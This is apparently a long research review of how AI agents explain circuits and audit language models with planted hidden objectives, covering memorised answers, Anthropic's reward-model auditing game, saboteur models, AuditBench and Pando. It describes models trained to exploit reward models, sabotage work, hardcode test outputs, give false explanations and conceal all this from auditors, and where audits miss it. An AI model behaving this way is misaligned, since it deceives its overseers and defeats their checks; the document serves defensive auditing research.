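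A patching test gave weaker evidence against the label. For each head, the researchers counted how often replacing its contribution made the correct answer at least one percentage point more likely, as would happen if the head had been suppressing that answer. This happened in 3 to 18 per cent of examples, depending on the head. Most of the 40 heads therefore seldom do clear harm, but many do not fetch the value in the way the label suggests, and the heads differ greatly despite sharing one label.

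People found these cases by investigating disagreements between the agent and the experts. The paper doesn't give the share of all disagreements that were resolved in the agent's favour, so we can't correct the accuracy figures for expert mistakes. The same problem would arise with attribution graphs, because two careful readers may group the features differently.

### Reciting the answer

An agent can also agree with an expert because it has read the expert's paper. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. The printed answer lists 16 of the circuit's 18 heads by layer and number, each under the correct role. It omits the two "negative" name movers, which make the copied name less likely, and one of its groups includes two heads that the experts did not place there. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the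 circuit but made more mistakes. For instance, it listed 7.6 as a head that suppresses the wrong name, but that head is not in the experts' list.

The agent's normal behaviour did not make this obvious. Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, though one from the single-pass system used the phrase "name mover". Its answers were also imperfect, which might have reassured a reader that they came from the data.

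For entity tracking, Claude said each time that it did not know the circuit, but it outlined a plausible mechanism in which early heads connect objects with boxes, later heads find the box in question, and the last heads copy the object's name. The final step agrees well with the experts' value fetchers. The middle of the mechanism agrees less well, because Claude suggested that the heads might copy information about the object itself, while in the published account they pass along the correct object's position. A judge choosing between four broad roles might not notice this difference.

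Good guesses are a problem even if no model has memorised anything, because the few well-studied circuits reuse the same types of head. An agent that knows these types has a good chance of being right before it begins its analysis. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, are part of three of the six circuits. Previous-token heads also appear in three, once in a "fuzzy" form.

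The problem will probably get worse with newer models, which may have been trained on the Haklay paper. Its appendix reprints the experts' groups for all six circuits, with the number of each head and a description of each role, so the training data would include the complete answer key.

### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results before the agent saw them. For each result, such as a list of attention weights, they made a shuffled copy and mixed the two:

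noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

The agent receives the true result at α = 0 and only the shuffled result at α = 1. The experiment used the GPT-2 IOI circuit and seven values of α, with three random seeds for each. If Claude were reciting from memory, accuracy should hardly fall as α rises. For both the agent and the single pass, accuracy changed little at moderate noise but dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7.

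The drop rules out the simplest form of memorisation, in which the experiments make no difference to the agent's answer. The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret. On one prompt, head 9.9 gave 0.87 of its attention to the recipient's name. At α = 0.6, the recipient would keep about 0.4 × 0.87 = 0.35, while another token, picked by the shuffle, would get about 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.52. An agent that saw only that prompt would be misled. But if each prompt has its own shuffle, the 0.52 goes to a different token each time while the 0.35 always goes to the recipient, so an agent that compares ten prompts can still find the pattern. At α = 0.9, the recipient keeps less than 0.1.

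An agent that has memorized the circuit would also do well at moderate noise, because it could recognize the circuit from weak evidence. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Even the drop at high noise doesn't rule out the possibility that the agent relied on memory. Its instructions were to base its conclusions only on actual results. A model that remembered the circuit perfectly might still follow those instructions and describe random data when given it. The same model could use its memory to fill in missing details when given clean data that matched the circuit it remembered.

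Mislabelling the heads would be a more direct test. The researchers could show the agent the real results for head 9.9 but say they came from head 3.0, which the experts say detects repeated words. If the agent described a detector of repeated words rather than a name mover, it would be following its memory instead of the evidence. The same test would work for an attribution graph of a famous example. If an agent receives the Dallas graph with the Texas features replaced by unrelated ones and still reports a step through Texas, it did not get that step from the graph.

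### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay's team also proposed a measure that needs no expert answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. A head's weights fall into two parts. The *KQ* part determines which positions the head attends to, and the *OV* part determines what it writes into the residual stream. For every pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers exchanged the KQ parts and, separately, the OV parts. They did this on 40 prompts and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

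d(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is 0 if they are identical.

The researchers then scored each grouping by its silhouette, the measure that Arora and colleagues applied to ADAG's groups. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

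s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.33. If the values are swapped, the score is −0.33, which means the head would fit better in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over all its heads.

| Task | Experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best | Single pass, mean | Single pass, best | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 | −0.28 |
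| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.24 |

The greater-than task does not appear. Its heads all belong to one expert group, and a silhouette score requires at least two.

On the main example, IOI in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups fit the distances best (0.21), followed by those from the agent (0.03), the single pass (−0.08) and random grouping (−0.28). The agent's lead over the single pass is about the same size as the variation between runs, which was 0.09 for the agent and 0.13 for the single pass. The single pass was slightly ahead on three of the other four tasks. The agent therefore has no clear advantage on this measure, as in the comparison with experts.

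Both systems beat random groups in every comparison, but sorting the heads separately for each token position helped them, because position alone separates many of the expert groups. The random groups matched the systems' groups in size, but the paper does not mention matching them by position. A comparison with random groups formed within each token position would show how much of the advantage came from Claude's descriptions.

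The two systems fail most clearly on entity tracking, where the experts scored 0.17 and even the best run of either system scored below zero. Many of the heads that the experts labelled value fetchers do not behave as that label says, but the experts' grouping as a whole still fits the model's behaviour much better than the machine-made ones. On coloured objects, the experts scored only 0.02, so either their groups are not very distinct or the measure does not capture what distinguishes them.

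To test whether the measure agrees with expert judgement, the researchers compared it with component assignment accuracy across runs. The rank correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.51 for acronyms, 0.38 for entity tracking, 0.32 for coloured objects and 0.03 for IOI in Pythia. The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because each set of descriptions produced five groupings.

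Still, neither Claude system saw the results of the swaps, so this check is more independent than ADAG's silhouette score, which came from the same profiles as the groups. Because results varied so much between runs, users could run an agent several times and keep the grouping with the best score.

The measure also has limitations. It doesn't use the descriptions, so relabeling the name movers as "heads that detect French" would not change the score. Two heads with the same role in different layers may fail the swap, because each has learned to read the residual stream at its own layer. Swapping two heads that have little effect on the output will change little, even if their roles differ. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and do not claim that it solves the problems they found.

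Researchers could run a similar test on an attribution graph by swapping the encoder vectors, and then the decoder vectors, of two transcoder features that an agent put in one supernode. This would test whether the two features function equivalently in the model.

### Circuits that no paper describes

Memorisation is easier to avoid if the circuits are new. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 84 small transformers that carry out simple programs, such as sorting or counting. The role of each of the 163 components is known because the programs are known. The paper leaves out two IOI models, citing the Haklay paper's finding on memorisation.

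The agent HyVE observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent repeats the process, for up to three rounds. At the end it assigns each component one of five role tags, describes it and states what the whole circuit does. Two language models mark the written answers, and the lower mark counts. The models' marks agreed well with those of human raters on a sample.

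| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | The same, without testing hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 24% |

The role-tag scores make the agents look better than they are. The benchmark has 43 attention components, the same as its number of "aggregators" and "routers" combined, which suggests that these two tags cover all of the attention components and the other three cover the MLP layers. If so, an agent could call every attention component an aggregator and every MLP layer a "mapper", the most common tag, and be right for 104 of 163, or 64 per cent. Qwen scored 67 per cent, which is hardly better. The description scores are more informative, and they show that even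 the best models often got the details wrong.

The last column is relevant to the tie between the agent and the single pass. When Khan and colleagues removed the step that tests hypotheses, Gemini described about 12 fewer of the 84 tasks correctly, and Claude about 8 fewer. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen, the difference was three or fewer. So experiments can improve the answers when the model can't remember them, at least for some models. But the earlier comparison also differed in that Haklay's single pass received patching results, whereas HyVE without its testing step had no interventions at all. The benefit may come from having such results, whether or not the agent chooses the experiments.

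Even when the circuits are new, a score for the final answer ignores how the agent found it. Khan's team gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without the fixed steps. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE running on the same language model, but it intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model under study. Even correct answers in those four cases are no evidence that it can read a circuit.

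*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) takes a different approach with MechEvalAgent, a system that evaluates a research agent's code and experiments as well as its conclusions. According to the developers' post *MechEvalAgent*, it checks whether the results support the conclusions, whether the code runs and can be reproduced, and whether the findings generalise. These checks could expose an agent that recited an answer and presented it as an experimental result. However, the ten replication tasks again use well-known circuits, including IOI, and the instructions give the agent the hypothesis to test. These tasks measure whether an agent can carry out a known analysis properly, which is easier than finding the explanation.

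Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit from an ordinary language model, the ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The original paper on this circuit appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the models tested, and Khan and colleagues based the reference answers on their own interventions. Three people rated the descriptions. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had given the best descriptions on the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result suggests that scores on artificial circuits may be a poor basis for choosing an agent for real ones.

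## Agents and human teams searching for planted hidden behaviours

Khan and colleagues could mark their agents' answers because people had written the program that each small transformer carries out. Researchers can also set up a known answer in a full-sized language model by training it to behave oddly and keeping the details from the investigators. The investigators then have to find out what is unusual about the whole model, rather than explain a given component or graph.

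In an *auditing game*, a red team trains a model to have a secret objective or habit. Blue teams study the model without knowing how the red team trained it, and each submits a report. The red team then marks each report against what it planted.

### A model trained to exploit its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with four human teams. The planted objective concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to give answers that score highly with a *reward model*, a second model trained to imitate human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot could learn to exploit.

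The red team made up 52 biases for reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. It first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written documents, from which the model learned that reward models have these biases. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and kept the other five for a test. The 52 behaviours are connected only by the claim that reward models favour them, so a model that had merely learned 47 of them would have no reason to show the other five. The trained model did exploit biases that it had not practised. Anthropic therefore describes the model's objective as doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

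At first the model readily revealed this, which would have made the search too easy, so the red team also trained it never to give the reason for its behaviour.

Three of the blue teams received the model and a representative sample of its training data, and one received no data. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. They asked the teams to identify its root cause and list the other bad behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and list those errors.

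The teams chatted with the model and noted its odd habits. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used *prefilling*, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. When those words looked like the start of private notes, the model sometimes went on to write that it should not mention reward models.

The three teams with access to the training data won, and the one team without it lost. Each winning team made its breakthrough when it found the small part of the data that discusses reward-model biases. A team could then read the list of biases in those documents or ask the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

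### What the features contributed

One researcher on the best-performing team found the training documents about reward-model biases in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse-autoencoder features that activated. One of these features responded most strongly to those documents.

This quick success shows that features can be used to search the training data, but it is weak evidence that they reveal knowledge the model is concealing. Anthropic later tested a simpler explanation, that the sentence matched the documents because both are about AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The researchers typed the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query, and it found the documents just as well.

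In a second, harder test of the features, the researchers started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate, and looked for the reason. A semantic search with the recipe as the query returned only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases, though most were presumably about food. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate, which search could not have established. However, the researchers already knew the answer, whereas a blue team would have had to notice the odd features among the ordinary ones. Anthropic concludes that the work does not settle whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

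### One agent and many agents

Researchers can restart an agent from the same state as often as they like, so they can remove a tool and count how many more runs fail. They can't repeat a game with the same people, who know the answer after the first attempt.

In July 2025, Anthropic reported how an *investigator agent*, which is told to find out what is unusual about a target model, did on the reward-model game. The agent could chat with the target, analyse the training data and use interpretability tools. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* describes the tools as similar to those of the human teams, and the task as identifying the root cause of the misalignment. In one published example, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a test confirmed it. Finding this symptom would not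 be enough to win, because the agent had to identify the root cause.

The agent won 13 per cent of the time under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to its wins, as they had been for people. Its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis. To address this, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and added an outer loop in which an agent aggregates their findings. The success rate rose to 42 per cent.

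Part of the gain comes from having more attempts. If each run wins with a probability of 0.13 and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs wins is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.13)ⁿ

If runs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one produces a correct report is 43 per cent for four runs and 75 per cent for ten. An outer agent that always recognised a correct report could therefore reach the published rate with about four runs. If it used more, either it missed some correct reports or the runs tended to fail together, which is likely when they all use the same language model and tools.

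The outer agent can also win when none of its runs would have won alone. One run might find the chocolate habit and another the bottled water habit. Each has a plausible explanation of its own, such as a taste for sweet food or a bias towards a certain product. Neither explanation fits both habits, so the outer agent has a reason to look for a cause unrelated to food or drink. Comparing runs in this way helps more in this game than it would in most tasks, because the 52 habits have nothing in common except their cause.

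### Three teams in four against 13 per cent

Four teams are far too few to show that people are about six times as good at this as the agent. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 per cent for the teams' underlying success rate. The pooled agents' 42 per cent is well inside that interval.

The single agent's 13 per cent falls just outside the confidence interval, but the interval accounts only for chance, and the conditions also differed in several ways. Researchers in a team can divide the work and correct one another's mistakes, so the pooled agents are a closer match for a team than a single run is. The agents and the teams also had different amounts of time. The teams' "three in four" combines two conditions, because all three teams with training data succeeded and the only team without it failed. Anthropic advises against drawing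 strong conclusions even about how the human teams compare with each other.

The agent had some advantages over the human teams. Anthropic developed it on the same game used to test it. The researchers took measures against overfitting but warn that the results may be unrepresentative. They also note that the agent sometimes fails where a person would not, for example by losing its place in a long investigation. A tool that helps the agent may therefore be of no use to a person, and vice versa.

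### When pooling loses the evidence

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a person and an agent working together. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, such as by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions were benign. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour from an auditor, so this game was much easier than the one with the reward models.

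An automated agent based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing a model in many conversations, produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. It also wrote a summary report and calculated average scores for each model. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models and got them all right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each sabotaging model and below 50 per cent for each benign one.

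Without Bowman, the agent's report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had caught the other two in its notes on individual transcripts, which almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but those flags did not reach the overall report and barely changed the average scores. If 10 of 2,100 transcripts showed clear sabotage and scored 9 instead of 2, the average would rise by 7 × 10 / 2,100, or about 0.03, and ordinary variation between models would hide that. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

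Combining findings from many runs can help or hurt, depending on the method. The outer loop in the reward-model game had to carry forward one good idea, whereas averaging dilutes a single damning transcript by giving it the same weight as each harmless one.

The benign versions also made this game harder than a real audit might be, because their training had left them somewhat erratic. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the production version of Sonnet 4.5. But a real saboteur might be much subtler. If a model performs only slightly below its ability, no single transcript is proof of sabotage, and the researchers have not seen their agents investigate that kind of pattern effectively.

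### Fifty-six models with 14 secrets

A test with a single planted objective is weak evidence about auditing in general, since one tool may happen to suit that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everybody else. Another leans towards Russia's interests, but only when the subject is policy.

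Every behaviour comes in four versions, because the researchers planted it in two ways and trained the model to conceal it in two ways. The planting methods were:

- *Transcripts*: the model trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Synthetic documents*: the model trains on 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. It learns from descriptions instead of demonstrations.

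In the March 2026 version of their paper, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, after this step, document-trained models revealed their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts, compared with 9 per cent for transcript-trained ones. They then used an automated attacker to provoke such confessions and rewrote the answers to remove them. The milder form of this concealment training, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger form, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

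The investigator agent runs on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always set a system prompt and talk with the target, and it receives at most one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten predictions. A run succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. The experiment consists of 11,648 investigations, with 16 runs for each combination of 13 tool configurations and 56 targets.

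| Tool added to ordinary conversation | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | A second model writes up to 100 openings of plain text, and the target continues them | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes messages as if it were the user, in many situations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A second model writes many prompts and the first words of each answer | 51.6% |
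| None | – | 35.5% |
| The same three without scaffolding | The agent writes every input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent can read 50 summaries of earlier Petri conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the target's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is a white-box tool, which means a tool that reads or changes the target's internal states. The other tools in the table are black-box tools, which need only inputs and outputs. "Scaffolding" here means that software and a second language model generate many inputs, so the agent only has to make one call and read the results.

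The other four white-box tools were sparse-autoencoder features, the logit lens, activation oracles and a second kind of steering, based on prefills that tend to provoke confessions. The value of the white-box tools depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, the five tools averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 for conversation alone. They made almost no difference on the corresponding transcript-trained models, and on both kinds of KTO model they were between three and four points worse than having no tool. These gains and losses nearly cancel, so the five tools together did about as well as conversation. Because honesty steering lowered their average, the other four must have been around three points better than conversation.

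The black-box results also vary with how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with milder concealment training and 82.6 per cent on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on transcript-trained models. The training format probably explains the gap, because a model that learned its behaviour from 40,000 documents tends to produce something like them when it continues plain text. On transcript-trained models with KTO, the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

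### Two cases where a tool made the difference

One document-trained model argues against AI regulation when someone brings up a specific law. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with sparse-autoencoder features. The tool listed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias showed. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

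Every white-box tool failed on the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling, which makes the target write the user's messages, raised the agent's successes to 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as an employee of different AI companies, asked the same questions, and saw that the answers differed. Teams in the human game had also made their target write the user's messages, since the reward-model chatbot had been trained to keep its secret only in its role as an assistant.

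### Good tools that did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without running an investigation. They ran the tool on a fixed set of inputs, then either gave all the results to Claude Haiku 4.5 at once and asked for ten predictions, or had a judge decide how many results were strong evidence for the true behaviour. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and offer three explanations.

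Agents often ignored their tools or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. On the document-trained behaviours that agents found reliably with the scaffolded version, they succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs with the plain version. When given prefilling, an agent often started the target's answer with words that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

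A tool can also distract agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, and none of the 14 behaviours is quite like that. With Petri, agents identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but successes on the animal-welfare model fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering misled agents by making targets admit to faults they did not have.

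The third explanation is that evidence is easier to recognise once the answer is known than to interpret beforehand. One target writes code that contains the expected test results instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder tool showed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which someone who knew the answer would see as closely related. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In another case, the Petri summaries explicitly described a model's rising enthusiasm, but agents classed it as sycophancy.

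Some of the gap reflects hindsight, because the judge of strong evidence knew the planted behaviour and only had to say whether a result pointed towards it, while the agent had to think of the behaviour itself. The test with ten predictions does not have this problem, and it is the better measure of how useful a tool's output is to somebody who does not know the answer.

For people who build tools for reading graphs, the most useful finding is probably that agents neglected the tools available to them. A well-labelled graph that contains the answer may still be little help to an agent that never requests the right part of it or doesn't know what to ask the model next.

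### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Some of the black-box tools' advantage over the white-box tools must come from showing the agent many more of the target's answers, so the scores do not simply show that black-box tools are better. The three black-box tools that won had a second model writing up to 100 prompts per call, and tool outputs did not count towards the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. Without scaffolding, the black-box tools were no better than conversation. The white-box tools had filters to remove noise, but nothing comparable to vary the inputs.

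The tools for autoencoder features, the logit lens and activation oracles were also less flexible than the ones people had used. They take no parameters, and each returns results for the same 50 general prompts. The best team in the human game had picked its own prompts, and people in the omelette experiment looked at features during the odd behaviour itself. An agent in AuditBench could do neither. If a behaviour appears only with Anthropic researchers, features recorded on general prompts may never reveal it, which would explain why the white-box tools failed on that model. The results are a reason for caution about giving agents internal evidence, but they do not measure how well agents read graphs, because none of the 13 configurations included an attribution graph or let the agent intervene on a feature of its choice.

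The investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and the researchers expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. However, they tuned their tools on 12 of the target models, covering six behaviours. One of these was the model that opposes AI regulation, so autoencoder features had their clearest success on a model the researchers had used to choose that tool's settings.

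The scoring is generous because each agent gets ten predictions. An agent that always lists sycophancy, flattery, self-promotion and seven other common faults will sometimes be right without having learned anything from the target. Scoring the agent's predictions for an unmodified Llama model against all 14 behaviours would show how often this happens. The generous scoring hardly affects the comparison between tools, since every configuration gets ten predictions, but it matters when applying the 58 per cent figure to an audit, because an agent with one correct prediction and nine false ones leaves people with ten leads to check.

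Another doubt is whether the planted behaviours are strong enough to find. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every target shows its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter condition for a smaller family of AuditBench models, built on Qwen3 14B. It required a model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and to exceed plain Qwen's rate by over 20 percentage points even at the low end of the confidence interval. Only 7 of the 13 models it screened passed. The same may not hold for the Llama models behind the main results, but where a planted behaviour is faint, a failed audit is partly due to the target. The paper reports that its own method exposed the hidden behaviour in all seven models that passed, but this rate cannot be compared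 with AuditBench's because the screening removed the unclear cases.

Targets can also have faults that nobody meant to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan their first set of investigations and found that some targets kept writing after their answer and made up the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts and almost only in KTO models. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where on average 11.2 per cent of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. An agent that had reported the invented replies would have been marked wrong against the answer key, even though its report was accurate.

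Even without such mistakes, planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones. Brief training on one subject changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes advantage of this. One of its two methods subtracts the original model's weights from the trained model's and keeps only the dominant direction of the difference, where the new behaviour is concentrated. The other exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-token scores to bring up words the trained model would rarely produce. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might not be concentrated in this way, and there might be no earlier model without the fault to subtract.

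### Naming a behaviour and explaining it

In AuditBench, an agent earns full marks for answering "the model is sceptical of AI regulation". It does not have to say which features are involved, what activates them or how they change the answer. The agent's best tool does not use the target model's internals.

In the reward-model game, teams also had to give a root cause. That cause was a fact about the model's training, and the documents that planted the objective also described it, so a team could win by reading the documents without examining a single feature. Text completion may score highly on document-trained models for a similar reason. In both cases the investigator recovers what the red team wrote, which is useful in an audit but is different from working out how the model produces the behaviour.

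Only the omelette experiment in that game tested a claim about mechanism, that features for reward-model biases make the model add chocolate. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) did something similar with six planted objectives, three hidden in a Mistral model and three in a Qwen model. They included promoting an invented dessert brand and defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles. The method first accounts for as much of the model's activity as it can with features shared by a panel of reference models, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the remainder. The resulting features were 5 to 22 times as active when the model was pursuing the planted objective as in the control texts.

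The planted objective appeared in all of the test answers before those features were suppressed and in none afterwards. Suppressing them only while the model processed the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength, so they act while the model generates its answer. On the control prompts, the objective was absent from the answers both before and after suppression, which leaves open whether strong suppression damaged the answers in other ways.

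This experiment has the opposite gap to AuditBench: nothing had to be discovered, because the researchers knew each objective and trained a separate autoencoder for it. Their result links a group of features to a behaviour but, like the omelette result, does not show what activates those features or how, step by step, they change the text. To grade an account of those steps, researchers would need to know beforehand how the model reaches its decision as well as what it does.

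## Tests on models with planted decision rules

Researchers can grade an answer more strictly if they plant a decision rule in a model instead of a behaviour. In AuditBench, an investigator succeeded by naming a tendency such as flattery, and in Circuit Oracle's hidden-word task, by producing one word. If researchers train a model to approve or reject cars by a rule they chose, the investigator has to state which properties of a car decide the answer and what the cutoffs are. The researchers can then compare the named properties with the true ones and count how often the investigator's rule agrees with the model on unseen cars.

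### How Pando plants a rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma-2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions about car purchases, film choices or policy violations. Each case has five fields with two possible values, such as new or used, and five numeric fields, such as price. The rule is a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question until a "leaf" gives the decision. A tree of depth d checks d fields on every path and has 2ᵈ leaves. Depths range from 1 to 4, and the cutoff for a numeric field can differ between branches. Each model learned its tree from 100,000 examples, and the researchers kept only models that decided more than 95 per cent of new cases correctly.

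The models also differ in how they explain themselves. Some learned to follow each decision with the true reason, others learned to give a false reason based on fields outside the rule, and the remainder learned no explanations. This lets the researchers control how much an investigator can learn by questioning the model. Without that control, a white-box tool may appear useful for finding something that the model would have revealed anyway. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder*. They express it as a limit on what a tool can add:

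0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. D stands for the cases already seen, V for the model's explanation, W for the tool's output, X for a new case and Y for the model's decision on it. I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction. The gain in accuracy from W has a lower limit of zero only for an ideal predictor, since extra information can make a real one less accurate.

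In the test, the investigator receives ten randomly chosen cases, along with the model's decisions and the output of at most one tool for them. GPT-5.1 writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other cases. The paper calls these systems agents, but they are closer to pipelines, because neither model can choose a case or run an experiment.

*Held-out accuracy* is the share of the 90 predictions that match the target model's decisions. The second measure, *field F1*, compares the fields named in the investigator's rule with the true ones:

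F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the fields the investigator named that are in the true rule, and R is the share of the true rule's fields that the investigator named.

### Right predictions from the wrong field

A hypothetical decision tree of depth 2 shows why both measures are necessary. The model outputs "yes" for front-wheel-drive cars under $40,000 and all-wheel-drive cars under $60,000.

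Suppose only two of the ten cars shown to the investigator cost between $40,000 and $60,000. The model outputs yes for the one with all-wheel drive and leather seats, and no for the one with front-wheel drive and cloth seats. Either the drive or the seats could explain the difference. The investigator chooses the seats and writes the rule "yes below $40,000, or below $60,000 with leather seats", which fits all ten cars.

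Pando draws car prices evenly from $5,000 to $100,000, so about 21 per cent of new cars (20,000 / 95,000) fall in the disputed range. The investigator's rule always agrees with the model outside that range and agrees half the time by chance within it, so it predicts 89.5 per cent of new cases correctly. But only one of the two fields the investigator names is among the two true fields, so its field F1 is only 0.5. Changing only the seats of a $50,000 car, and then only the drive, would expose the error, but Pando does not let the investigator ask these two extra questions.

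An investigator can also know the right fields and still predict badly. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so ten cases leave at least six unseen. If all leaves are equally common, ten random cases cover 7.6 of them on average. Someone who knew every question in the tree but had to guess the decision at unseen leaves would be right about 74 per cent of the time. Poor predictions on deep trees are therefore weak evidence that a tool failed to find the fields.

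### What the tools added

*Gradient attribution* measures how much a small change to each input token would change the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then adds up the results for each field. *Relevance patching* does the same with modified rules for the backward pass, similar to those ADAG uses to trace neurons. To question the model, the researchers prefilled its answer with its decision and the word "because", then let it write ten more tokens. The table gives percentages averaged over all four depths.

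| Added to the ten cases | Accuracy: no explanations | True | False | Field F1: no explanations | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
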